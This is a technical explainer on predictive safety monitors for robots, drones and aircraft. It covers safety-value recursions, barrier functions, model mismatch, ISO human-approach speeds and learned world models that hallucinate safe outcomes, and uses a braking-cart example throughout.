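# What predictive safety monitors miss: wrong models, hidden agents and hazards nobody modelled

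## How a predictive safety monitor works and what it assumes

A predictive safety monitor is a component of a robot or vehicle that forecasts where a proposed action leads and blocks the action if the forecast ends in a failure. Engineers call it a safety filter when it also chooses a replacement action. The monitor treats proposals the same way whether they come from a human pilot, a conventional controller or a neural network. This is its main attraction, because a neural network that steers a car is very hard to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) argues that the filter is generally easier to verify because it only has to keep the machine safe, not perform a task well.

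One such filter has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously computes the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up. When that path cuts into the terrain or a buffer added above it, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

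A monitor can miss a harm, or it can raise a false alarm and block a harmless action. The requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Lift doors, by contrast, should accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because a passenger who is wrongly blocked can take the stairs.

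### One monitoring cycle

The monitor begins each cycle with raw readings from cameras, range finders or wheel sensors. It uses them to estimate the state, which is the set of quantities it uses to describe the robot and its surroundings. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) requires the state to contain enough variables to predict how the whole system will behave, which is hard to achieve.

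The monitor then applies its dynamics model, a rule f that predicts the next state from the present state s and the proposed action a. It checks whether the predicted state is in the failure set, the states that the designers have declared to be failures, such as the car being off the road or the drone touching a building. If it isn't, the monitor sends the action to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback action such as braking or retreating. The cycle repeats with new readings, 200 times a second in the navigation filter of *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

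The test is easy to get wrong if it checks only the next state. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s, its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s², and the monitor runs ten times a second. The cart covers 0.2 m in each cycle. A monitor that tested only whether the next state was a collision would approve full speed until the wall was 0.2 m away, and the cart would then hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s with its brakes fully on. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that an unsafe action may not immediately break a constraint, but it can carry the system into states from which no later action can prevent a violation.

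### The safety value and the filter rule

The remedy is to test the predicted state for what can still happen after it. Let l(s) be the margin to failure, a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the cart, l is the distance to the wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the machine will have at any time from now on, provided that it acts as well as it can. It satisfies a recursion:

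V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

The inner term is the best safety value among the states that the available actions lead to. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and the present margin, because a trajectory is only as safe as its worst moment. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes this as the minimum of the present safety and the future safety under the best control. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer usually solves it by applying it repeatedly until the values stop changing. Where V(s) is negative, even the best actions end in failure, according to the model.

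For the cart, we can work out V by hand. The best action near the wall is full braking, and the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 4/4 = 1.0 m. V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, so at 3 m from the wall it is 2.0 m, and at 0.8 m it is −0.2 m. At that point l is still 0.8 m because the cart has not yet hit the wall, but even with full braking it will do so at about 0.9 m/s.

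The filter rule compares V with a threshold ε:

carry out a if V(f(s,a)) ≥ ε; otherwise carry out the action that makes V(f(s,a)) largest

If the cart's monitor has a margin of ε = 0.2 m, it just allows another cycle at full speed when the cart is 1.4 m from the wall, because the predicted distance is 1.2 m and the value is 0.2. At 1.2 m from the wall, the predicted distance is 1.0 m and the value is zero, so the monitor rejects the action and brakes, and the cart stops 0.2 m short of the wall. In theory ε could be zero, but *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) notes that practitioners often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays.

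### Three classical constructions

Few machines are as obliging as the cart, and engineers have three established ways of building the test for the rest.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes V itself. The designer lays a grid over all the states, sets V equal to l at every point, and applies the recursion backwards in time until the values stop changing. Uncertainty is handled by treating the calculation as a game. The controller picks the action that raises V most, and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor, that lowers V most within stated bounds. The result is the largest region from which the machine can stay safe, so a filter built on it interferes as little as a correct filter can. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the grid method at about six. An inverted pendulum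 has only two, and Wabersich and colleagues solved it on a grid of 101 by 201 points in roughly a minute on a laptop.

A designer who uses a control barrier function accepts a smaller safe region than the largest possible one so that a formula can describe it. The designer looks for a function h that is zero or above throughout a safe region, and requires that h never fall faster than a limit that shrinks to zero at the region's edge. This condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In each cycle, an optimiser picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition. For the cart, h = 4d − v² works, where d is the distance and v the speed, and setting α(h) = h caps the acceleration at −2 + h/(2v). At 3 m from the wall, the cart may hold its 2 m/s but not speed up. If it is still doing 2 m/s at 2 m, it must brake at 1 m/s², and it needs its full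 brakes only at 1 m. The monitor intervenes earlier and more gently than under the switching rule. However, a valid h is hard to find. On the pendulum, the barrier function that Wabersich and colleagues chose gave a notably smaller safe region than reachability did.

In model-predictive shielding, the monitor simulates the proposed action for one cycle and then the fallback for long enough to reach a state already known to be safe, such as standstill, so it needs no stored function. For the cart, that means simulating a second of braking. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the known safe state, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the machine carries out the fallback, which the monitor already checked in an earlier cycle. Auto GCAS works on this principle. Where the dynamics are uncertain but bounded, the monitor simulates the whole set of possible paths, and all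 of them must avoid the failure set. The predictive safety filter, a closely related method, searches for a new backup path in each cycle. With a look-ahead of 20 steps, it altered the pendulum's desired inputs less than the other practical methods that Wabersich and colleagues compared, but it needed several orders of magnitude more online computation. With a look-ahead of two steps, it did worst. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulated recovery may also be more sensitive to noise.

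### Monitors built on a learned world model

All three constructions assume that someone can write down the state, the dynamics and the failure set. This is easy when the hazard is a wall, but nearly impossible when a robot is gripping an open bag of sweets, because the cameras cannot see where each sweet lies in the bag and nobody has a usable formula for how soft plastic folds.

Nakamura and colleagues replaced the hand-written parts with learned ones. An encoder compresses camera images and joint positions into a latent state, a long list of numbers whose meaning the designers do not choose. A learned dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action; encoder and dynamics together make up a world model. A failure classifier, trained on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe, gives a negative number for failures and so takes the place of l. Reinforcement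 learning then fits V and a fallback policy to trajectories that the world model generates, so that the robot need not spill anything further in order to learn. For the fitting to converge, the recursion needs a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z is the latent state and z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the resulting cycle. The encoder infers the present latent state from the last prediction and the new image. The dynamics model then predicts the state after the proposed action, the value network scores that prediction, and the filter compares the score with ε.

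The arrangement can work well on hazards that nobody could have specified by formula. In a simulated task from Nakamura and colleagues, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. During one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the failure classifier flagged only the last frame, in which the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. For the bag of sweets, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories on a real arm: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. They then attached the filter to a controller deliberately trained on bad grasps. In a small test of 15 runs each, the controller spilled sweets in 11 runs without the filter and four with it, and three of those four spills lost a single sweet.

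Designs differ in where the safety labels enter training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) distinguishes between training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the second approach and adjusts the entire world model based on the classifier's errors, which is meant to help the latent state retain information relevant to safety. How the safety margin is learned also affects which interventions work well. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that learning the margin as a safe-or-unsafe classifier makes V jump abruptly. This suits a monitor that switches to the fallback, but not a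 barrier function, which corrects actions gradually.

The training data must supply what the designer no longer writes by hand. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that their implementation carries no formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

### The guarantee is a conditional

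Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of filters are instances of one scheme. For monitors with hand-written models, a theorem guarantees that the machine never enters the failure set, whatever the controller proposes, if two conditions hold. The monitor must approve an action only if the fallback could keep the machine safe afterwards under any disturbance within the assumed bounds, and the fallback must pass this test when the machine starts. The guarantee holds because every approved action leaves the fallback available, as does the fallback itself, so the machine always has a safe option.

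Safety holds if the dynamics model (or the stated bound on its error), the state estimate, the failure set and the fallback are all correct. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a guarantee means that a system will avoid a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions, though critics sometimes read it as a promise of absolute safety. Recent papers often state these conditions. The guarantee for the navigation filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* holds only in a static environment, with an accurate model, full knowledge of the state and a valid learned barrier function. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds conditions on timing and hardware, because late perception can void the guarantee and a shared fault in power, memory or state estimation can disable both the controller and its safeguard.

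A margin allows for some error, but all the errors use up the same margin. When the cart starts to brake 1.2 m from the wall, its 0.2 m reserve is enough to cover brakes that deliver 1.67 m/s² instead of 2, a true speed of 2.19 m/s instead of 2, or a delay of a tenth of a second, but if any two of these happen together, the cart hits the wall.

The dynamics can be wrong because the floor is wet, because the load is heavier than in testing, or because the designers tuned the monitor in a simulator that does not match the real machine. A learned world model can predict a harmless outcome for a harmful action. The designers can state a bound on the error, but the bound can also be wrong, and *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that robust guarantees depend on getting it right. A very large bound makes the monitor too restrictive. If the monitor must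 allow for brakes as weak as 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop the cart and begins to intervene at more than twice the necessary distance, and if it must allow for no brakes at all, it can never let the cart roll towards the wall.

The state estimate can be wrong because of noise, a broken sensor, or a person standing behind a shelf where no sensor reaches. Much of the theory sets these failures aside; Wabersich and colleagues, for instance, assume that the state is measured directly. An estimate can also be accurate in every variable but leave out one that matters. The cart's state includes only its distance and speed. If somebody has stacked a loose crate on top, the monitor has no variable for the crate and can't predict that it is about to slide, however accurately it measures the other two.

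The theorem can hold while people come to harm if the failure set omits a hazard. A cart that stops 0.2 m from the wall with wet paint all over the floor has satisfied its guarantee, because the failure set included the wall but nobody thought to add the paint.

The fallback must also be safe where the machine uses it, not just where the designers tested it. Braking, for example, is a poor choice for a cart on a railway crossing. Similarly, under the Auto GCAS requirements, the system must not start its pull-up while the aircraft is refuelling in mid-air.

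## When the real robot does not move as the model says

The cart from the previous section starts to brake 1.2 m from the wall and stops with 0.2 m to spare if its brakes deliver the 2 m/s² that the dynamics model assumes. If they deliver only 1.2 m/s², the cart needs 4/2.4 = 1.67 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it hits the wall at about 1.06 m/s with its brakes fully on. The monitor calculated the stopping distance correctly from the model, but the model overstated the braking. Model mismatch is the difference between predicted and actual motion. Engineers call it a sim-to-real gap when it arises because they built the model or the monitor in simulation.

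A delay has a similar effect. If 0.3 s pass between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes engage, the cart travels another 0.6 m at full speed and has 0.6 m left. It then hits the wall at 1.26 m/s even if the brakes are as strong as the model assumes, and at 1.6 m/s if they are weak. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the cart reaches the wall with 28% of its original energy if only the brakes are weak, 40% if there is only a delay, and 64% if there are both.

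### Where the mismatch comes from

Ordinary changes are enough to weaken braking this much. If the friction coefficient between the wheels and the floor is 0.2, a cart can slow down at about 2 m/s² at most, and a wet floor that lowers the coefficient to 0.12 reduces that limit to 1.2 m/s². Payload has the same effect when the limit comes from the brake rather than the tyres' grip. A brake that slows a 60 kg cart at 2 m/s² exerts 120 newtons, and with 40 kg of cargo the same force gives 1.2 m/s². A motor that has reached its maximum torque also delivers less than the controller commands. Delays build up in the sensors, the computer, the network and the motors.

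Contact is harder to model than any of these because the forces appear suddenly. A gripper one millimetre short of a box exerts no force on it, but moving one millimetre further can knock the box over. Whether the box slides or sticks depends on a friction coefficient that the robot usually cannot observe.

Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Engineers often prefer simple models because a computer can evaluate them fast enough for real-time decisions, according to Mitsch and Platzer's (2016) paper on *ModelPlex*, a method for checking a machine against its model while it runs. Theorems about simple models are also easier to prove. Wabersich and colleagues count deriving, fitting and verifying accurate models among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller.

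### How the error grows with the forecast

A monitor has to look several seconds ahead, and over that time a small error can become a large one. Suppose that the real machine and the model start from the same state and receive the same actions. Let d be the largest error in the model's rates of change, and let Δ be the gap between the real state and the predicted one. The gap grows for two reasons. The model is wrong about how the machine moves, which adds at most d per second. The model is also forecasting from a state that has already drifted, and this adds at most L × Δ per second. L is the model's Lipschitz constant, which means that if two states differ by some amount, their predicted rates of change differ by at most L times that amount. Adding up both effects over T seconds gives

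Δ(T) ≤ (d/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

With d = 0.1 and L = 1, the gap is at most about 0.01 after a tenth of a second, but it can reach 0.17 after one second, 1.9 after three seconds and 14.7 after five. A model can therefore look very accurate when engineers test it one step at a time and still be useless for a five-second forecast.

The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual error may be much smaller. For the cart's braking error of 0.8 m/s², the formula allows a gap of up to 1.37 after one second, but the real cart is then 0.4 m from its predicted position and 0.8 m/s faster than predicted. The formula is of little use at contact, because two nearly identical states can lead to entirely different motions, which makes L enormous.

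Shortening the forecast would reduce the error but also hide failures that take longer to develop. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) tested different forecast lengths on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance, using a filter whose model was exactly right. With five-second forecasts, the filter approved states from which the Segway later failed. Ten seconds were enough, and thirty made no visible difference. With L = 1, however, going from five seconds to ten raises the ceiling on the error about 150-fold.

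The exponential growth applies to a forecast in which nothing corrects the drift. A machine that steers itself back towards its predicted path can do much better. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, use a corrective controller for this, and their filter updates its error bound at every step by a rule of the form

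new bound = ρ × old bound + w

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the correction pulls the machine back, and w is the most that one step's disturbance can add to the error. With ρ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, an error bound that starts at zero never exceeds 0.1, however long the forecast. The filter then keeps the predicted path far enough from every constraint to allow for this error. The paper's only demonstration uses a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper.

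Correction also needs some force in reserve. A plan for the cart would have to use less than full braking so that the controller could brake harder when the cart ran too fast. The filter in the running example brakes only at the last moment and at full force, so it cannot brake any harder if the cart is going too fast.

### Planning for the worst case

The standard repair is to state how wrong the model may be and to demand safety for every error within that limit. In the recursion for the safety value, the disturbance w is the move of the imaginary opponent from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

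V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s,a) + w) }, where the size of w is at most w̄

For the cart, the worst disturbance is always the weakest braking within the bound. If the designers also allow for a delay, they add the distance the cart covers before the brakes engage. The table shows the effect of these allowances when the monitor keeps its 0.2 m reserve.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which a cart doing 2 m/s must brake | Highest speed allowed 1 m from the wall |
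|---|---|---|
| Brakes of 2 m/s², no delay | 1.20 m | 1.79 m/s |
| Brakes of 2 m/s², 0.3 s delay | 1.80 m | 1.29 m/s |
| Brakes of 1.2 m/s², no delay | 1.87 m | 1.39 m/s |
| Brakes of 1.2 m/s², 0.3 s delay | 2.47 m | 1.07 m/s |

The monitor uses the last row even for a cart with good brakes and no delay. Between 2.47 m and 1.2 m from the wall, it prevents that cart from driving at full speed, although full speed would be harmless. These false alarms are built into the method. The last row also combines the weakest brakes with the longest delay. If each occurs independently in one stop out of a hundred, they occur together in one out of ten thousand, but the monitor slows the cart every time.

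There are two ways to make the monitor less conservative. One is to limit the probability of failure instead of ruling out every failure within the bound. Knoedler and colleagues point out that such methods typically require the distribution of the disturbance, not just its largest value. The other is to learn from data. Wabersich and colleagues describe filters that correct the model from recorded motion and keep a margin for the remaining uncertainty. For example, if a cart's measured braking on today's floor were 1.9 to 2.1 m/s², its monitor would not need to assume 1.2 m/s².

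In either case the guarantee holds only if the real robot stays within the stated limit. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real machine may deviate from the model without limit. Designers usually have to estimate the limit from a finite number of tests. Suppose that engineers brake the cart 200 times, never measure a deceleration below 1.3 m/s², and set the limit at 1.2 m/s². Even if the 200 stops are a fair sample of normal use, they cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 1.5% of stops fall below the limit. The tests also give no information about braking on spilled oil. If oil reduces the deceleration to 0.6 m/s², the cart starts to brake 1.87 m from the wall, as the robust calculation requires, and still hits it at 1.33 m/s.

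### What tests have shown

Knoedler and colleagues also ran one of the clearer hardware tests, on a Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors. Their model treated the drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, although in reality an onboard controller imperfectly converts position commands into motor speeds. They generated six random flight paths, put a circular obstacle where the paths were densest, and flew the paths with two versions of the same barrier-function filter. One version assumed that the model was perfect, while the other treated the model's error as an unknown acceleration within set limits.

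In the second version, a laptop simulates a backup manoeuvre over the next five seconds, in 50 steps, under 64 sequences of disturbances. It does this a hundred times a second, each time taking the worst of the 64 outcomes as the safety value and changing the drone's command as little as that value permits. Disturbances at the extremes of their range often do the most damage, so the program draws some from the extremes and the rest from the whole range.

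At the main setting, the filter that assumed a perfect model let the drone collide every time, but the filter that allowed for disturbances never did. The team also varied α, the function that limits how fast the drone may approach the edge of the safe region. With a small enough α, the first filter also avoided the obstacle, because a drone that approaches slowly has room for error. But nobody could have known in advance how small α had to be, whereas the second filter was safe at every value tested. Six paths around one obstacle are a small sample, but the comparison is informative because the two filters differed only in how they treated the model's error.

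The same team simulated the Segway with a mass that now varied within known limits, running 25 disturbance sequences from selected starting states. Only the filter that allowed for disturbances kept the vehicle safe in all of them, but it intervened earlier than the version that did not. A predictive safety filter that ignored the disturbance violated the constraints in every case. However, the test disturbances came from the range the filter was designed for, so these simulations test the calculation but not the choice of range. Sampling weakens the guarantee further, as Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge. The filter is robust to the 64 sequences it has simulated, but it may have missed a worse one.

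In manipulation, a robot often learns how heavy or slippery an object is only by handling it. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) simulates two robot arms passing a box from one to the other. The monitor was not given the box's mass or its friction against the grippers. It first simulated the whole handover with best guesses for both, and picked out the moments when the grip came closest to slipping or the motors came closest to their limits. It then recalculated only those moments for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction (48 values of each). The mass was highly uncertain, with a standard deviation more than three times the best guess.

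This saves a lot of computing, but it can miss hazards in two ways. First, each recalculation covers a single time step and starts from a state in the best-guess simulation. A much heavier box would have changed the arms' path before that step, and it might have slipped at a moment that looked harmless in the simulation. Second, the monitor gives each outcome a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the point of failure, and averages the scores, weighted by the probability of each mass and friction value. If 95% of the probability carries a score of 0.1 and the remaining 5% carries a score of 1, the average is 0.145. A designer who accepted anything below 0.2 would approve a handover with a 5% chance of a dropped box.

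Johansson and colleagues also assume that the simulator models the robot itself perfectly. Their test shows how a monitor can handle uncertainty about an object, but they leave the sim-to-real gap in the robot for later work.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

A monitor can also compare the motion it predicted with the motion its sensors measure. ModelPlex does this for machines that engineers have already proved safe in a model. The proof applies to the real machine only if the machine fits the model, so ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that a computer can check against sensor readings in every cycle. A theorem prover derives the formula in advance, so the machine only has to do simple arithmetic.

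Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank. Suppose that the water must not rise above a 10-litre mark, that the tank holds 9.5 litres and that the controller takes a reading at least once a second. The proved rule allows an inflow of at most (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three checks from this model:

- The controller monitor checks the proposed inflow against the rule before the valve moves. It would replace a command of 0.7 litres per second with a safe one.
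- The model monitor compares each reading with the one before. The new volume should equal the old volume plus the inflow multiplied by the elapsed time, apart from some slack for effects that the model leaves out.
- The prediction monitor asks whether the next reading could be unsafe if the tank deviates from the model by a stated amount. If the valve may let in 0.3 litres per second too much, it allows a command of only 0.2.

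The model monitor alone can detect a fault too late. If the controller commands 0.5 litres per second and a faulty valve lets in 0.8, the next reading may show 10.3 litres. The monitor detects the fault, but the water is already above the mark. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a deviation may have made the system unsafe by the time the model monitor finds it, so they added the prediction monitor. If the prediction monitor approved the last command and the deviation stayed within the stated limit, the tank is still safe when the model monitor raises the alarm. Without such a limit, the alarm still starts the fallback as early as possible, but the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the tank safe.

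The cart shows how little time there may be to react. After one cycle of braking, its speed should be 1.8 m/s, but the sensors measure 1.88, a clear sign of weak brakes. By then the cart is 1.01 m from the wall and needs 1.47 m to stop. The alarm would not help either, because the fallback is full braking, which the cart is already doing. The monitor could not have noticed the error earlier, because the model predicted the cart's motion perfectly while it rolled at a steady speed. The model was wrong about braking, which the cart had not yet tried.

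One answer is to try the action early. Braking briefly 3 m from the wall would have shown the same difference while the cart still had plenty of room to stop. Johansson and colleagues have the robot perform a safe probing action on the real object and use the result to narrow its estimates of mass and friction. But a probe only measures present conditions, so the cart may test its brakes on dry floor and later need them on a wet patch.

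Sensor noise creates another gap. If speed readings are uncertain, the model monitor must tolerate small differences, say 0.05 m/s per cycle, or it will raise constant false alarms. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. The difference after each cycle is 0.04 m/s, so the check passes every time. Because each comparison starts from the latest reading, the small errors never add up to an alarm, and the cart still hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. The designers can close this gap by making the safety margin cover any error too small to raise the alarm. A tolerance of 0.05 m/s in a tenth of a second corresponds to 0.5 m/s² of missing braking, so they should assume brakes of 1.5 m/s² and allow 1.33 m for the stop, plus the monitor's reserve.

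*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) later strengthened ModelPlex's link to real hardware by extending the chain of proofs from the model to the program that runs on the machine. It also tested the resulting controllers and monitors on commodity robots. The proofs do not establish that the physical world behaves as the model assumes, so the monitors check this during operation. Frequent alarms are useful even when nothing goes wrong, because they show that the model needs revising.

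### When people move faster than the model assumes

A robot that works near people needs a model of their motion as well as its own. In factories, the model of human motion is often a single number. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between a robot arm and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when the person comes too close. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the requirements in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. According to IBF Solutions, its content is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot systems.

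The shortest permissible distance is a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. Sr is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and Ss is its stopping distance. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the monitored zone before the sensors respond, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

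Where the sensors cannot measure how fast someone is moving, designers commonly assume the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety devices, whose 2010 edition also gave a speed of 2.0 m/s for distances below half a metre. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), still uses speeds for walking and arm movements, and expressly excludes running, jumping and falling.

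Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and needs another 0.4 s to stop. In that half second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. The robot covers 0.1 m while reacting and 0.2 m while braking. With another 0.1 m for the last three terms, the protective distance is 1.2 m, and two thirds of it depends on the assumed walking speed.

Now suppose someone runs towards the robot at 4 m/s. The monitor responds at 1.2 m, as designed, but the runner reaches the arm after about a quarter of a second, when the arm is still moving at 0.64 m/s. Even if the sensors make no error and the whole 0.1 m allowance is available, the robot stops in time only for people moving at up to 1.8 m/s, a brisk walk. To stop in time for the runner, the monitor would have to respond at 2.4 m. The protected area around a fixed point would then grow from 4.5 to 18 square metres, and the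 robot would stop for many people who were just walking past.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) notes that companies typically set a robot's speed for the most restrictive collision possible at its workplace, and this caution lengthens every production cycle. Measuring each person's speed would let the robot keep a shorter distance from people who are walking, but someone can start running after the measurement, and the robot in this example needs half a second to stop.

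The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is defensible in a factory, where an employer can keep the public out, train the staff and put up a barrier where someone might run. ISO describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", though it notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. ISO 13855 covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over, and ISO/TS 15066 excludes robots outside industry, although ISO suggests that the specification's principles may be useful elsewhere. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown. But a designer who uses 1.6 m/s for a robot in a school corridor cannot rely on decades of factory experience, because the children there are younger than the standard assumes and they run.

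## When a learned world model predicts safety and is wrong

A hand-written dynamics model usually goes wrong in ways that engineers can describe, such as assuming stronger brakes than the car has. A learned world model can go wrong in stranger ways. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that drives at a constant speed, can only steer, and must stay out of a circle and a rectangle. The world model learned to predict images of the car from recorded drives, none of which entered the rectangle. When the researchers had the model forecast a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car headed in and then suddenly appeared in a safe place elsewhere on the map.

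A monitor built on this model approves the drive because the predicted path ends in safety and the failure classifier's training data included no cars in the rectangle. The error can also hide hazards that the classifier was trained to recognize. The safety value assumes the best available action, so a single false prediction can raise it. If nineteen out of twenty steering commands lead to a crash and the model wrongly predicts that the twentieth makes the car jump to safety, the monitor counts the state as safe.

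Researchers call such predictions hallucinations. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word for any output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. A hallucination can start in the encoder, the dynamics model, or the decoder that turns latent states back into pictures, and an early error carries over into later stages. The monitors described here make their decisions from latent states, so errors in the encoder and the dynamics model affect them most.

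Gaps in the training data can also make a monitor too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives in which a similar car only went straight or turned left. The resulting monitor marked states as unsafe whenever the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. With complete data, the same method had kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states from which an exact calculation showed that escape was possible.

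When the training data left out right turns, the model lacked some of the robot's escapes, so the monitor raised false alarms. When the data left out the rectangle, the monitor missed a real hazard. Engineers can notice a missing escape during testing because false alarms keep stopping the robot from taking harmless actions, but a missing hazard gives no such sign before the accident.

### Ensemble disagreement as an alarm

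Seo and colleagues treat the world model's uncertainty as a hazard in itself. Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of small neural networks to the world model, ten for the car and five for the robot arms in their later tests. The networks start from different random weights, but all learn from the same recorded data to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Their predictions nearly match where data are plentiful but can diverge where there are none, because training does not constrain them there. Ensemble disagreement, the spread between their predictions, therefore suggests that the world model may be unreliable too. This evidence is indirect because the ensemble is separate from the world model, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not accurately reflect the world model's uncertainty.

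The spread alone would confuse ignorance with chance. Nobody can predict exactly where a dropped block will come to rest, however many drops they have watched. Each network therefore predicts a variance as well as a mean, and UNISafe computes

u = H(average of all the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose there are only two networks, and one predicts a block at 10 cm and the other at 12 cm. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.38. If each gives a standard deviation of 10 cm, u is only 0.005, because the two predicted distributions overlap almost entirely.

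UNISafe then changes the margin to failure from l(z) to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the largest disagreement that the designers accept and κ is a positive scaling factor. A step with u above ε now counts as a failure even if the predicted state looks harmless. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the monitor also intervenes before a step that the ensemble cannot predict becomes unavoidable, and the fallback learns to steer back towards familiar states.

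The alarm has to check the step from one state to the next, including the action. The car that jumped out of the rectangle ended up in an ordinary place, so its final state didn't look suspicious. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region, and compared each monitor with an exact solution. With ensemble disagreement, the monitor correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the alarm measured only how familiar the predicted state was, the monitor identified just 56% of the unsafe states.

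*MEND* (2026), which scores the predicted latent state patch by patch, may have the same difficulty. It can move suspicious patches towards states that the model treats as valid, or save them for retraining. Moving them can make a forecast more plausible, but that may not help when the forecast was already plausible, as with the jumping car.

The car test also favoured UNISafe, because the failures lay in areas the training data didn't cover. In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the area beyond the edge of the map was unfamiliar but safe. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there, so that the filter wouldn't treat the area as a hazard. A robot in a kitchen has no such information about which unfamiliar places are harmless.

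The alarm helps less as the data improve. For the circular obstacle, the team combined 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in a collision. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that a monitor classifies correctly. With no random drives, the plain latent filter scored 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 50 random drives, the scores rose to 84% and 93%. With 500, both filters reached 97%.

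### Blocks and towers

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The team trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The last row of the table shows a variant of UNISafe that uses the plain spread of the predictions, without correcting for chance.

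| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain spread | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The variant had the fewest failures, but it succeeded less often than the arm with no filter. Failure rates alone can't rank these filters, since a filter that never let the arm move would have a 0% failure rate. UNISafe's 20% failure rate is the better result because UNISafe also had the most successes, although it made more than five times as many interventions as the plain filter.

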